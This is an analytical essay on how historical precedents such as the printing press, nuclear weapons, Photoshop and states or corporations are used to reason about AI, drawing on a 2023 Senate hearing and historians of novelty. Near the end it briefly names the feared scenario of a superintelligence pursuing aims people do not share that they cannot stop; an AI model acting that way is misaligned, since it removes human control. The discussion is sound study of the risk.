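# Appeals to Historical Precedent in Judging Unprecedented Technologies: When They Aid Understanding and When They Disarm Concern

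## What an appeal to precedent claims

An appeal to precedent is an argument that a new thing will turn out like some earlier thing, or that people should treat it the same way. Judges and generals often argue this way, and so does almost everyone when a technology is new, since older technologies are the only experience they have to go on. Artificial intelligence (AI) has attracted an unusual number of these comparisons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, mentions comparisons to the invention of fire, climate change, nuclear fission and a hypothetical first contact with aliens.

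An appeal to precedent can help people understand a new technology, but it can also settle a worry that nobody has looked into or start one for no good reason. On 16 May 2023, a US Senate subcommittee questioned three witnesses about regulating AI, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to wide public notice. The transcript, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains more than a dozen appeals to precedent, which makes it useful for telling these effects apart.

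Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which "diffused knowledge and power and learning widely", or "more like the atom bomb". He thought nobody in the room could know, because "the answer has not yet been written". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in his opening statement, "We think it can be a printing press moment," but added that people would have to work together to make it one. Later, Senator Richard Durbin asked how an international authority could regulate AI fairly across borders. "There is precedent," Altman said. "We've done it before with the IAEA." He was referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments founded in 1957 and which inspects nuclear activities around the world.

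### The four parts of the argument

An appeal to precedent needs four parts: a past case, a new case, a claimed likeness between them, and a conclusion about the new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes much the same structure, in which two things are alike in certain known respects, the familiar one has a further feature, and the other is therefore inferred to have that feature or a similar one. The conclusion is never certain, and the strength of its support varies enormously. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes, because similar equations govern both. The philosopher Thomas Reid noted in 1785 that other planets circle the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had inhabitants. Most comparisons between AI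 and the printing press are much closer in strength to Reid's argument than to the engineers'.

Speakers rarely state all four parts. Altman's argument for an AI version of the IAEA had a past case, a new case and a conclusion, but only half of the likeness between the cases. He pointed out that there are few competitive AI chips, that their supply chain is narrow and that the United States has power over the companies. He left listeners to fill in that bomb-makers also depend on scarce material that inspectors can watch. Hatz finds that several proposals for governing AI do state this link, treating advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium.

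Here are two other arguments from the hearing, one reassuring and one alarming, with the blanks filled in. Altman made the reassuring one after Hawley asked whether AI models might help campaigns or foreign governments steer voters. Several senators made the alarming one, most plainly Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing.

| Part | Reassuring | Alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Past case | Photoshop, software for altering pictures | Social media, which Congress left largely unregulated |
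| New case | AI models that could mislead voters | AI that generates text, images and voices |
| Claimed likeness | Each makes convincing fakes that the public has not met before | Each reached a huge public before lawmakers had written rules |
| Conclusion | People will soon learn to be suspicious | Serious harm will come before the law does, unless Congress acts now |

Putting the argument in this form makes its weak points easier to see. Altman said that people "pretty quickly developed an understanding that images might be Photoshopped", but he offered no evidence of how quickly, or of how many people. The similarity between the two cases is even more doubtful, because a doctored photograph stays the same while people examine it, whereas a chatbot responds and adjusts to the person using it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher who testified beside him, added that the manipulation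 may be too subtle for its targets to notice, and suspicion is not much help to people who don't know when to be suspicious. Altman partly conceded this, saying that AI would be "like that, but on steroids" and would need regulation and public education as well as responsible companies. His full comparison was therefore fairly careful, but repeating only the part about Photoshop makes the argument much more comforting and less sound.

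Altman also attacked the social media comparison, again by denying the likeness: "this is not social media". He called ChatGPT a "single-player experience", in which a person uses a tool to produce something and can then check or change it. That is a fair description of the product in 2023. It is a weaker answer to Blumenthal, whose point was mainly that Congress had acted too late, since lawmakers can also be late in responding to a single-player technology.

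### The jobs people give a precedent

The two men disagree partly because they use the same past case for different purposes. People use precedents to explain, to predict, to justify a rule, and to calm or alarm an audience, and the standard a comparison has to meet depends on its purpose.

Blumenthal expected people to look back on ChatGPT in a decade as they now look back on the first cell phones, "those big clunky things". The comparison is mostly explanatory. It helps anyone who remembers an early phone see today's product as a crude first version, but it doesn't show what later versions will do. Teachers use water to explain electricity in the same way. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) describes the analogy, in which the pump stands for the battery, a narrow pipe for a resistor, and pressure for voltage. Pupils are meant to transfer relations, such as more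 pressure producing more flow, and not water's physical properties. Some people picture a moving crowd instead, and the psychologists noted that no single analogy for electricity has all the correct properties.

In the 1982 technical report on the same study, Gentner and Gentner concluded from their interviews and experiments that the structure people import from a familiar thing influences what they infer about an unfamiliar one. An analogy meant as an explanation can therefore lead people to a prediction that nobody has argued for. Someone who thinks of AI as an early cell phone may come to expect a gadget that gets steadily better and does nothing until its owner picks it up.

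A precedent supports a prediction only if whatever produced the earlier outcome is at work again, however vivid the comparison. At the hearing, Altman described the history of technology as "one long technological revolution" and expected AI, like earlier machines, to leave people with better jobs. This is a continuity argument, a claim that something new is the latest stage of a long process and so needs no special response, although Altman did want the government to soften the effect on workers. Marcus agreed that new technologies had always brought new professions, but he said that "past performance history is not a guarantee of the future" and expected AI that matched people's general abilities to eventually replace a large fraction of human work. They disagree about whether people will still move on to other tasks when machines can learn those tasks too, and the record of past jobs cannot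 settle that by itself.

A precedent needs a different kind of similarity to justify a rule. Senator Lindsey Graham observed that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and he asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman agreed, and he called the comparison "a great analogy" when Senator Peter Welch returned to it. Accepting the argument meant believing that AI, like a bad reactor, can hurt a great many people who never chose the risk, and that licensing reduces the danger. It did not require believing that a chatbot works like a reactor. Blumenthal had doubts about whether licensing reduces the danger. "For every success story in Government regulation, you can think of five failures," he said, and he included the IAEA among his examples.

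An appeal to precedent can calm or alarm people even when the precedent is nothing like the new technology, whereas its other uses depend on a likeness. Comparing AI to the printing press makes it sound like progress, and comparing it to the atom bomb makes it sound like catastrophe, whatever AI turns out to do. It is reasonable to want to calm people who are more frightened than the facts warrant, but a comparison is a problem when it changes only their mood.

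A comparison can serve one of these purposes well and still be useless for another. Social media is a reasonable warning about slow legislatures, but it is a poor template for liability law because Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, rests on the idea that the site only carries other people's words. Marcus pointed out the "fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content", and Altman did not think Section 230 was the right framework.

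The nuclear comparison divides in a similar way. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that much of their value did not depend on close similarity. Scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition overall, because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Some of them still use arms race theory, such as the idea that rivals seeking an advantage can raise the danger for both, to work out how an AI race might differ. Others cite the 1940s proposals for international ownership of nuclear technology. Those proposals failed, so they are poor evidence that such a scheme would work, but they show that serious governments once discussed it, which makes an equally radical idea about AI harder to dismiss.

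OpenAI's leaders illustrated the same split six days after the hearing. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* describes a blog post in which Altman and two co-founders proposed an inspection authority like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. In the same post they wrote that such systems would have "power beyond any technology yet created". The two statements are compatible, since a technology can be unprecedented even if there is precedent for inspecting it. Even so, that precedent may not amount to a model. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that history offers lessons but not blueprints.

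### One case, many cases, or a story

The IAEA is a single precedent. If the facts are right, it shows that states that distrust each other can set up an inspectorate, but not how often such attempts succeed.

People who appeal to precedent often count past cases, and the result depends on which cases they count. The set of past cases chosen for comparison is called a reference class, and the share of them in which an outcome occurred is the base rate. A logic textbook on Pima Open gives the example of Alice, a student who has taken four philosophy courses and got an A in each. Suppose her next course is formal logic, which is full of symbols, and she has barely passed every mathematical course she has taken. Her record in philosophy courses suggests she will get an A, while her record in courses with symbols suggests a lower grade. Both records are accurate, so choosing between them requires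 knowing what the new course is like.

The same difficulty arises with technologies, on a larger scale. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists seven upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet and notes that none was a true singularity, a break after which familiar laws and institutions stop working. Societies eventually learned to govern them all. But the list includes the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange alongside the printing press and nuclear weapons, and it is not obvious what they have in common beyond being very disruptive. Makrehchi does not rely on the count alone, and he expects AI to be governable in its ordinary effects but still to carry a small chance of something far worse.

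Myths are a third kind of precedent, and speakers at the hearing used them too. Blumenthal mentioned Pandora's box. Senator Cory Booker said that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle" and that nobody could stop AI moving forward. Genies are fictional, so the image is no evidence about what people can stop. Booker's claim may be true, but it needs other support, such as the number of countries and companies building AI. Marcus replied that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles". He said that machines that can substantially improve themselves did not exist yet, and that people might not want to build everything they could. Marcus changed an image of helplessness into one in which some decisions were still open, but his version wasn't evidence either.

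### Misleading in either direction

To disarm concern is to lower people's worry, or their readiness to act, without showing that the danger is small. Suppose a tenant smells gas but goes back to bed because a neighbour says, "It smelled like that last winter and it was nothing." The neighbour has disarmed the tenant's concern. Had the neighbour first checked the boiler and found it sound, the tenant would have had a reason to go back to bed. The smell may be harmless in either case, so an appeal to precedent can disarm concern even when its conclusion is true.

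Sam Altman appealed to precedent at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) reports that he again called for something like the IAEA, and that he said of employment: "Technology always disrupts jobs; we always find new and better things to do." Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* reports that he said in the same keynote that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years off. If that forecast is right, the earlier technologies he was generalizing from had no such abilities, and his reassurance about jobs needs some argument that the difference does not matter. Altman gave a partial argument that deserves consideration and does not depend on precedent, which is that people care more about other people than about machines and will move into work that depends on this.

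Alarming precedents can mislead as badly as reassuring ones. When President Lyndon Johnson weighed American intervention in Vietnam, he drew on the 1938 Munich negotiations and the Korean War. Munich had taught a generation that giving way to an aggressor invites a larger war, which made intervention look like the cautious choice. The Strategy Bridge's *A Strategist’s Cast of Characters* cites both precedents as analogies that did not fit the situation, and offers the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam itself, as the case to consider instead.

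Comparing a new technology to an alarming precedent does not always raise concern. An analysis in *Foreign Affairs* warns that comparing AI to the atom bomb can make people too hopeful about AI. According to *Norocul se poate epuiza* ("Luck can run out"), a September 2026 report on the analysis by the Romanian news outlet Digi24, people who use the nuclear model tend to overrate how well nuclear control has worked. They also overlook that AI models are easy to copy and mostly belong to private companies.

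### An order for the checks

Someone who has to judge one of these arguments can take the questions in this order, and apply them just as strictly to a conclusion they like:

1. Write out the four parts, and decide which job the precedent is there to do.
2. Ask whether any past case can bear on this one, or whether the new thing is too different.
3. Check what happened in the past case, then compare it with the new one point by point, differences included.
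4. If the argument rests on a count, find out who chose the cases and what the count leaves out, especially when the cases are old alarms that came to nothing.
5. For a forecast, look for the causes that drove the earlier outcome and see whether they are present now.
6. For a rule or an institution, find out whether it worked the first time, and what it depended on.
7. For a myth, separate the pattern in the story from any claim about fact.
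8. Look at what the comparison does to the people who hear it. The legal researcher Matthijs Maas, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, argues that each way of describing AI obscures some of its features while it highlights others.

The question of whether past cases can teach us anything about a new technology comes early because, if they can't, most of the later work is pointless. Durbin raised a version of this question before any witness had testified, when he asked whether AI was "a quantitative change in technology or a qualitative change". From what experts had told him, he thought it was qualitative. If he was right, it is unclear how much the senators could learn from the printing press, the bomb or any other past case.

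## Whether the past can speak to something without precedent

Durbin's question, whether AI differs from earlier technologies in degree or in kind, is part of a much older argument about what people can learn from history. For about two thousand years, educated Europeans commonly answered with Cicero's phrase *historia magistra vitae*, "history, the teacher of life". They saw history as a store of examples that let a sensible person learn from other people's mistakes without repeating them.

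In 1811 the phrase *historia magistra vitae*, "history is the teacher of life," still had great authority, sometimes more than the examples deserved. Prussian officials were arguing about the state's debts, and one of them, Oelssen, wanted to pay them off by printing paper money. When no argument would move him, Friedrich von Raumer, then a government secretary, asked whether he had forgotten what Thucydides wrote about the evils of too much paper money in Athens. Oelssen agreed that this experience was "certainly of great importance" and gave way. Raumer knew that Athens had no paper money, but he guessed that Oelssen would rather give in than seem badly read. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck retells the story in *Historia Magistra Vitae*, an essay in the 2004 translation of his book *Futures Past*, and remarks that Oelssen yielded to a formula and not to an argument.

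### How the old lesson weakened

People can learn from historical examples only if circumstances stay basically the same, a condition they hardly noticed while it held. If human nature is constant and society changes slowly, a ruler can read about an ancient treaty that failed and expect something similar. Frederick the Great remarked in old age that the scenes of world history repeat themselves and only the names need changing. People still disagreed about the lessons. Montaigne thought histories contradicted every general rule, while his contemporary Jean Bodin read them to find general rules. Frederick also complained that examples teach nobody and that each generation insists on its own stupidities. But Koselleck points out that this complaint is itself a lesson from experience, so it did not seriously weaken the idea that people can learn from history.

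The condition began to fail in the second half of the eighteenth century, and Koselleck tracks the failure through changes in German usage. From about 1750, writers increasingly preferred *Geschichte*, which mainly meant events themselves, to *Historie*, which meant an account of them. They had treated *Geschichte* as a plural, and a dictionary of 1748 described such histories as a mirror in which readers could learn what to do and what to leave undone. By the 1770s people were using the word as a singular, for one process that takes in everything. Readers can apply the lesson of one history to a similar case, but they can't do this with a process that happens only once.

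People had also begun to expect a different future, a change that Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history at Bielefeld University, describes in *History Begins in the Future* (2018). Kant thought that humankind had yet to reach maturity, and Condorcet ended his outline of human progress with an epoch that still lay ahead. Someone who expects the future to differ from the past has less reason to look to Roman history for guidance. Koselleck quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote that now that the past no longer lights up the future, "the mind of man wanders in obscurity".

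People still used the past, but they asked how a thing had developed and where it was heading instead of looking for a repeat. Altman used history this way when he told the senators about "one long technological revolution".

### Simon's case against long histories

Simon argues in *Why the Anthropocene Has No History* (2017) that this second use of the past can do harm. The paper is about the proposed geological epoch in which human activity alters the whole planet, and about scholars who explain that epoch by searching for its origins.

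His argument starts from the way modern historians make sense of anything new, by presenting it as the latest stage of a long process. He cites the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought that seeing change as a process separated the modern age from the past more deeply than any other single idea.

Some dangers don't fit this pattern, he continues, because with them people expect what he calls unprecedented change, "a singular event expected to defy all previous human experience". For the climate, that event would be the point at which natural processes take over the warming that people started and people lose control of it. Such an event has to be prevented quickly. The longer the history a historian uses to explain the danger, the less urgent prevention seems, because the danger looks like what Simon calls "business as usual".

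Simon's 2018 chapter has the better examples. In *The History Manifesto*, the historians Jo Guldi and David Armitage report a debate over whether people began changing the climate 250 years ago with the steam engine, five to eight thousand years ago with farming, or eleven thousand years ago when human hunters spread and animals died out. Simon objects that it would have been little help to delegates at the 2015 UN climate conference to learn that they had been living in the Anthropocene for eleven thousand years. He has the same objection to histories of robots. When people feel uneasy about intelligent machines, a historian replies that Europeans have been fascinated by automata since antiquity, which amounts to asking what all the fuss is about. He writes that the job of developmental history is "to domesticate the new".

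Simon extends the idea from climate to technology. As early as 2017 he named superintelligence as the most illustrative example of unprecedented change, although he noted that it was still speculation, whereas people could already feel the climate changing. In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019) he groups AI with climate change and nuclear war as ways people might push themselves past a point of no return and lose control of their own condition. He limits his objection to history that turns everything into a stage of development. He grants that movements for social emancipation still need this kind of history, and he leaves room for other kinds.

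The claim is still too strong in one place. Some scholars prefer the name Capitalocene to Anthropocene because they blame capitalism for the damage rather than humanity in general. They look to the past to find out who did what, and they want justice. Simon thinks this demand is legitimate but incompatible with the demand for prevention. It is hard to see why, since an investigator who traces a poisoned well to a factory's old dumping ground learns both whom to blame and what to stop. A long history can even make a danger more alarming if it shows that something has been building up all along.

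Simon offers no measurements of how readers react to long histories, so his claim that they lose their sense of urgency is a conjecture that needs experimental testing. He also uses "unprecedented" to mean a way of perceiving change, not a property of the change itself, and says his argument doesn't depend on whether the feared events ever happen, so he can't distinguish between two very different cases. In the first, villagers are frightened by a rising river until a historian shows them that it has reached the same height every spring for three hundred years. They go home less worried because they have learned something. In the second, someone built a dam upstream last autumn, and the villagers are afraid that it will burst. The historian's records are still accurate, but if the villagers go home because of them, the historian has disarmed their concern without anyone looking at the dam.

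### Seeing the new through old categories

Arendt similarly criticized the explanations people gave for Hitler and Stalin. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she warned against deriving the unprecedented from precedents. The obvious precedent was tyranny, which philosophers had discussed since Plato. A tyrant uses terror to crush opponents and can ease off once they are gone. But under totalitarian rule, she argued, the terror grew after the opposition had collapsed, and it fell on people who had done nothing. Anyone who classed these governments as tyrannies would have expected the terror to end once it had served its purpose.

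The political philosopher Eric Voegelin reviewed Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* in 1953 and thought she had missed a much longer history, which he traced back to medieval sects that hoped for salvation in this world. Arendt replied that the event of totalitarian domination was unprecedented, whatever the origins of its ideas. She seems to be right about this, since a new kind of government can draw on old ideas. But Voegelin's kind of history could still help explain why people found those ideas attractive.

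In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, recalls that people called the first motor cars horseless carriages. She argues that people automatically interpret a new thing through categories they already have, and so overlook the parts that don't fit.

She applies this to the companies that record what people do online, predict from the records what they will do next, and sell the predictions. In an article from the same year, *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff writes that this form of business "is not inevitable but it is unprecedented". The familiar category here is privacy, and she considers the complaint that the companies are eroding it misleading. In her view, the right to decide what stays secret has moved from many individuals to a few firms that guard their own secrets carefully.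 Someone who thinks only about lost privacy may ask for better app settings and never ask who gets to decide what stays secret.

Zuboff herself uses precedents to explain what is new. The historian Karl Polanyi described how the market economy turned human life into labour, nature into real estate and exchange into money, and she adds private experience to his list. She compares the lawless power of the new firms to that of the big industrial companies of America's Gilded Age, and recalls that workers and customers eventually got laws passed against the worst of it. Her account also contains a simpler reason why the public was slow to notice. Google hid what it was doing, so people had no chance to put it in the wrong category, and outsiders learned how profitable it was only when the company sold shares in 2004.

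A California Supreme Court justice and a University of Chicago law professor reviewed her book for the *Harvard Law Review* in *Economies of Surveillance*. They credit her with detailed and persuasive accounts of particular harms. But they question the "radical discontinuity" she sees between surveillance capitalism and what came before, and they prefer the plainer label "surveillance economies". They also think she mixes real insights with hyperbole and gives too little weight to the benefits of the new tools. Close scrutiny matters more, they add, when an account like hers catches the public mood, because it can then shape the law for a long time. Calling something unprecedented can alarm people without showing that the danger is large.

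"Horseless carriage" was a partly accurate description of the motor car. Like carriages, cars run on roads, carry passengers and can hit pedestrians, so a town that had dealt with carriages knew something useful about these things, but its experience didn't help with exhaust fumes.

### Old features in new things

Simon concedes more to the other side than a title like *Why the Anthropocene Has No History* suggests. In the 2018 chapter he grants that people can make sense of the unprecedented only by associating it with something they know. His solution is to treat earlier breaks as the precedent, picturing history as a series of unprecedented changes in which new kinds of subject keep replacing old ones. This preserves the sense of danger but offers little guidance, because someone who learns that there have been breaks before still knows nothing about what this one will bring.

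His strictest definition also causes trouble when he applies it to AI. He says that an unprecedented change brings into existence a subject with "no origin and no past condition from which it could unfold", but engineers built AI systems on decades of computing research and trained them on text that people had written. AI is therefore not unprecedented in the sense of having no past, though it may well be in the sense of having effects that nobody has lived through. Much of the quarrel over novelty comes from switching between these two senses, and a historian who has shown where AI came from has not yet answered worries about what it will do.

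Koselleck himself moved towards a middle position. Stefan-Ludwig Hoffmann and Sean Franzel, who translated his later essays, explain it in *Translating Koselleck*. He liked a joke by the Viennese playwright Johann Nestroy, that love stories always revolve around the same thing but start and end so differently that watching them never gets boring. Events surprise the people who live through them, and yet they unfold in recurring ways. In one of his last essays he sorted what recurs into five groups:

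- conditions that existed before humans, such as climate
- biological needs that people share with animals
- things only people have, such as work and law
- patterns within events
- patterns within language

These layers change at different speeds, and he thought historians can observe how they interact only after separating them. As the translators summarise him, "we need to know what repeats in order to understand what is new."

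This is a good answer to Simon, because looking for precedents and looking for novelty turn out to require the same inventory. But it doesn't refute his complaint about historians who stop once they find what repeats. In an excerpt from the 2019 book, he accuses scholars of applying their existing categories to something new until it "no longer looks challenging".

Theodoros Pelekanidis, reviewing Simon in *Critique of nation-state history is still relevant* (University of Oulu, 2022), sympathises with him but denies that a whole society could ever share one sense of history. He also thinks Simon pays too much attention to technology and ecology and too little to politics. He gives the example of five nuclear powers that pledged in January 2022 never to fight a nuclear war, while keeping their weapons. The governments knew that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and not business as usual,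 but they didn't trust one another. If distrust is the usual obstacle to preventing a disaster, a better sense of novelty won't remove it. Another reviewer, Riebeling, in *Strange Futures, New Subjects* (2021), called Simon's book groundbreaking but also thought it raised questions about politics, continuity and rupture that theorists would have to face.

Simon has since taken up this question in *Taming the Anthropocene*, an interview with the historian Alexandra Medzibrodszky. He says there is no one form of historical understanding, and that a society has several ways of relating past, present and future, which sometimes contradict one another. This answers Pelekanidis's first objection fairly well. It also weakens any general claim about the effects of long histories on people, since different audiences may bring different expectations to the same history.

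### States and companies as earlier machines

Runciman (2023), a professor of politics at Cambridge, argues in *The Handover* that states and corporations are a precedent for AI because they are artificial agents with superhuman powers, which people have been building for hundreds of years. "We have lived this story before," he writes. In his account, people created them to overcome human limitations and became richer, safer and longer-lived as a result, but states and corporations also fight world wars, wreck environments and could still kill everybody. Futurists use "the Singularity" for a future moment when machines surpass people and change human life beyond recognition. Runciman calls the transformation that states and corporations brought about the First Singularity, so AI would bring the second.

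Runciman draws his precedent from modern states, although the Catholic Church and the Roman Empire were also powerful artificial bodies and would give him a longer history. He says that ancient Rome was not a robot and that modern states have more in common with smart machines than with their ancient forebears, because people can copy a modern state from one place to another. The same blueprint has made Denmark and South Korea prosperous, though they have little else in common. Runciman therefore chooses his past case for a particular feature rather than its age, which is more careful than the histories Simon attacks. He also acknowledges a limit to the comparison. States and companies consist of people and have never entirely escaped their human make-up, and he worries that thinking machines may change that.

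Some readers still found Runciman's book reassuring. Blake Smith, in the *Literary Review*, thought it made AI appear "if not less terrifying, then at any rate less radically new". A hostile reviewer in the *New Statesman* (2023) found "political quietism" in Runciman's detached tone.

The journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus took a different view in the *New Yorker*. His review, *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, begins with the comfort people get from hearing that a frightening new thing resembles an old one. The historian Daniel Immerwahr, for example, suggested that the history of photography should make people feel better about deepfakes, because faked photographs are about as old as photography and the public has mostly coped. Altman's point about Photoshop was the same. Lewis-Kraus thinks it reasonable to find such arguments persuasive, but he says they assume that history is continuous,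 that change is more or less gradual, and that people remain able to deal with new problems the way they dealt with old ones.

The last of these assumptions matters most. Someone making a continuity argument has to show that the new technology descends from earlier ones and also that whatever protected people at the earlier stages will still be there. In Altman's argument about jobs, that protection was the supply of work that machines couldn't do.

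Runciman's precedent offers no such protection, so it is not comforting. Lewis-Kraus reads him as reversing the usual argument. AI researchers use "the alignment problem" to mean the difficulty of getting a powerful system to pursue what people value. On Runciman's account, people have had this problem with states and corporations for centuries, have never solved it, and have recently seen it get worse. If he is right, the continuity between AI and these institutions is a reason for concern.

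Lewis-Kraus also questions how far the comparison can go. States are "persons without scruples", as Runciman says, but people run them, and people can in principle listen to an appeal. An AI that didn't share human values would not respond to one. He makes a similar point about murderous sociopaths. Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be moral, but clever killers are a precedent against this. Humanity has always managed to contain such people before they could threaten everyone, but a superintelligence with the same character might command resources that no killer ever had. The precedent therefore supports the alarm, and the possibility of greater resources adds to it.

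### A singularity two centuries old

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, May 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi take the continuity argument further. They argue that the Singularity began with the Industrial Revolution and is still going on, and that AI is best understood as another stage of it. They compare AI to markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which they call social technologies because these reorganise relations between people on a very large scale.

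Large language models can be compared with prices, census categories and crime figures because all of them are simplified summaries. Large institutions depend on such summaries because no official or trader can take in a whole society, and a language model summarizes an enormous body of text. Every summary leaves things out, and somebody usually gains or loses by the omission. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain with bad to reach a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked technical. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, central officials took grain that the villages could not spare, and more than 30 million people starved.

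Farrell and Shalizi use cases like these to work out what might go wrong when governments rely on AI. Officials may trust a fluent summary that hides an inconvenient problem. People whom a system treats badly may be unable to say what it did to them, as the Chicago farmers were. These warnings are not reassuring, and they are more specific than most predictions of utopia or doom. Farrell is blunter in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, which adapts an earlier talk for his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He quotes a 2010 essay in which Shalizi wrote that "the Singularity has happened" and described markets and bureaucracies as inhuman systems that treat men and women like straw dogs. Farrell thinks people have lived among monsters for so long that they have forgotten how strange the monsters are.

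So a long history doesn't have to make a danger look harmless, and Simon's rule fails here as a general rule. It may still hold for one danger, a machine with goals of its own. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should not regard large models primarily as intelligent agents, and the 2026 essay depends on that premise. Farrell and Shalizi go further and call it a category error to think of the models as self-motivated agents in the making. If the premise is right, fears of a machine with its own goals are misplaced, and bureaucracy is a good past case. If it is wrong, the comparison fails for exactly those fears. Farrell and Shalizi themselves mention that governments already use AI agents to carry out tasks. This doesn't prove that the agents have motives, but it is a reason to check the premise, and we can't do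 that by studying the history of markets and bureaucracies.

They acknowledge that AI "is not just one of the social technologies of the past", that they are making no predictions, and that they are not testing their approach against its rivals. Yet they hope to move debate "decisively away" from whether AI will transform the human condition. That is reasonable advice for social scientists deciding what to study, but it gives no one else a reason to consider the question closed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology" that will spread slowly. Whether they are right is a separate question about forecasting.

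### Listing what is new

A technology can look old or new depending on how specifically we describe it. AI has many precedents if we describe it as "a powerful thing that people made and might lose control of", but none if we describe it as a neural network trained on much of the world's writing. Both descriptions are true, so the choice between them has to depend on the harm that people are worried about.

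The practical first step is therefore to write down the features that are supposed to be new, in words specific enough to check, and to ask which of them the feared harm depends on. The villagers would write down "dam". For AI the result might look like this:

| Feared harm | What it depends on | How new that is |
|---|---|---|
| An office relies on AI summaries that misdescribe some of the people it serves | Summaries that leave things out, and officials who trust them | Mostly old: harvest figures and grain grades bear on it directly |
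| A government uses AI to watch its citizens much more closely | Records about everyone, and a way to combine them | Partly new: states have long kept files, but scattered files were hard to put together |
| A superintelligence pursues aims that people don't share, and they can't stop it | An agent that outthinks people and doesn't need their cooperation | New: every state and company so far has needed human staff |

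In the first row, the harm would arise even if the summaries did not come from a neural network, so past cases are worth considering carefully even for someone who thinks that AI is a complete break with history. In the third row, the harm comes entirely from what is new. A person could know everything about the East India Company and still not know whether such an agent is possible, or whether anyone could control it. Although that ignorance does not make the danger likely, it means that the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as tests of actual systems.

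The middle row is the hardest case, and probably the most common. Farrell and Shalizi observe that a large organisation often doesn't know what it knows, because one useful paper is in a field office in Nebraska and the figures that would explain it are in Florida. Some freedoms depend on governments having this problem. A historian of police states can say a good deal about what governments do with files on their citizens, but those governments had trouble connecting the information they held, and language models may remove that limit. How well the historian's account applies now depends partly on how much of people's safety came from the law and how much from that limit.

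## Checking the past case and comparing it point by point

Even a relevant past case can mislead, because people often remember it wrongly or notice only its similarities to the present. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May set out a method for using history to make decisions. When a precedent comes to mind, they advise setting it aside and first separating what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what is presumed, meaning treated as true without having been established. They then list the similarities between the past case and the new one, followed by the differences, before asking what the past case teaches.

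A vivid precedent comes with a whole story, and people who start from it tend to fill gaps in what they know about the present with details from the past. Neustadt investigated a decision in which he thought this had happened.

### The flu that officials remembered

Early in 1976 a few soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught swine flu, and one of them died. Experts thought the virus was similar to the one that caused the pandemic of 1918 and 1919, which killed more than half a million Americans. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire population. *The swine flu affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a report commissioned by the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, describes what followed.

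Vaccination began in October. Within about ten weeks more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, roughly a fifth of the population and about twice the share that any earlier flu campaign had reached. The disease never reappeared. In mid-December officials stopped the programme because they feared the vaccine was causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and sometimes death. Later studies estimated the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. Health authorities also lost a good deal of public trust.

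In March 1976, a sheet laid out by Neustadt and May's method might have looked like this:

| Heading | Entries |
|---|---|
| Known | The virus had passed between soldiers at one base and resembled the 1918 virus. Most people under fifty had probably never met anything like it. Companies could make a vaccine by autumn. |
| Unclear | Whether the virus would spread beyond the base, how ill it would make people, and how often a vaccine given to everyone would do harm |
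| Presumed | A new strain that passes between people goes on to cause a pandemic, and a virus like the one of 1918 kills like the one of 1918. |
| Likenesses to 1918 | The type of virus, and an outbreak among healthy young men in an army camp |
| Differences from 1918 | No world war was moving troops around. Doctors had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows flu. Weeks after the outbreak, nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere else. |

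The case for vaccinating everyone that winter depended heavily on the entries in the "presumed" row. According to Shortform's *Thinking in Time Summary*, Neustadt and May concluded that people focused so much on the 1918 pandemic that they neglected crucial differences.

One of the government's expert advisers, Russell Alexander, had suggested making the vaccine and holding it until there were clear signs of a dangerous pandemic. He said this so mildly that some colleagues later recalled only something vague about stockpiling. His suggestion separated two decisions that officials, with 1918 in mind, had treated as one. The possibility of another 1918 was a good reason to have vaccine ready, since 200 million doses could not be made quickly, but injecting healthy people required some evidence that the disease was coming. Neustadt and Fineberg likewise criticised officials for committing early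 to more than they needed to decide.

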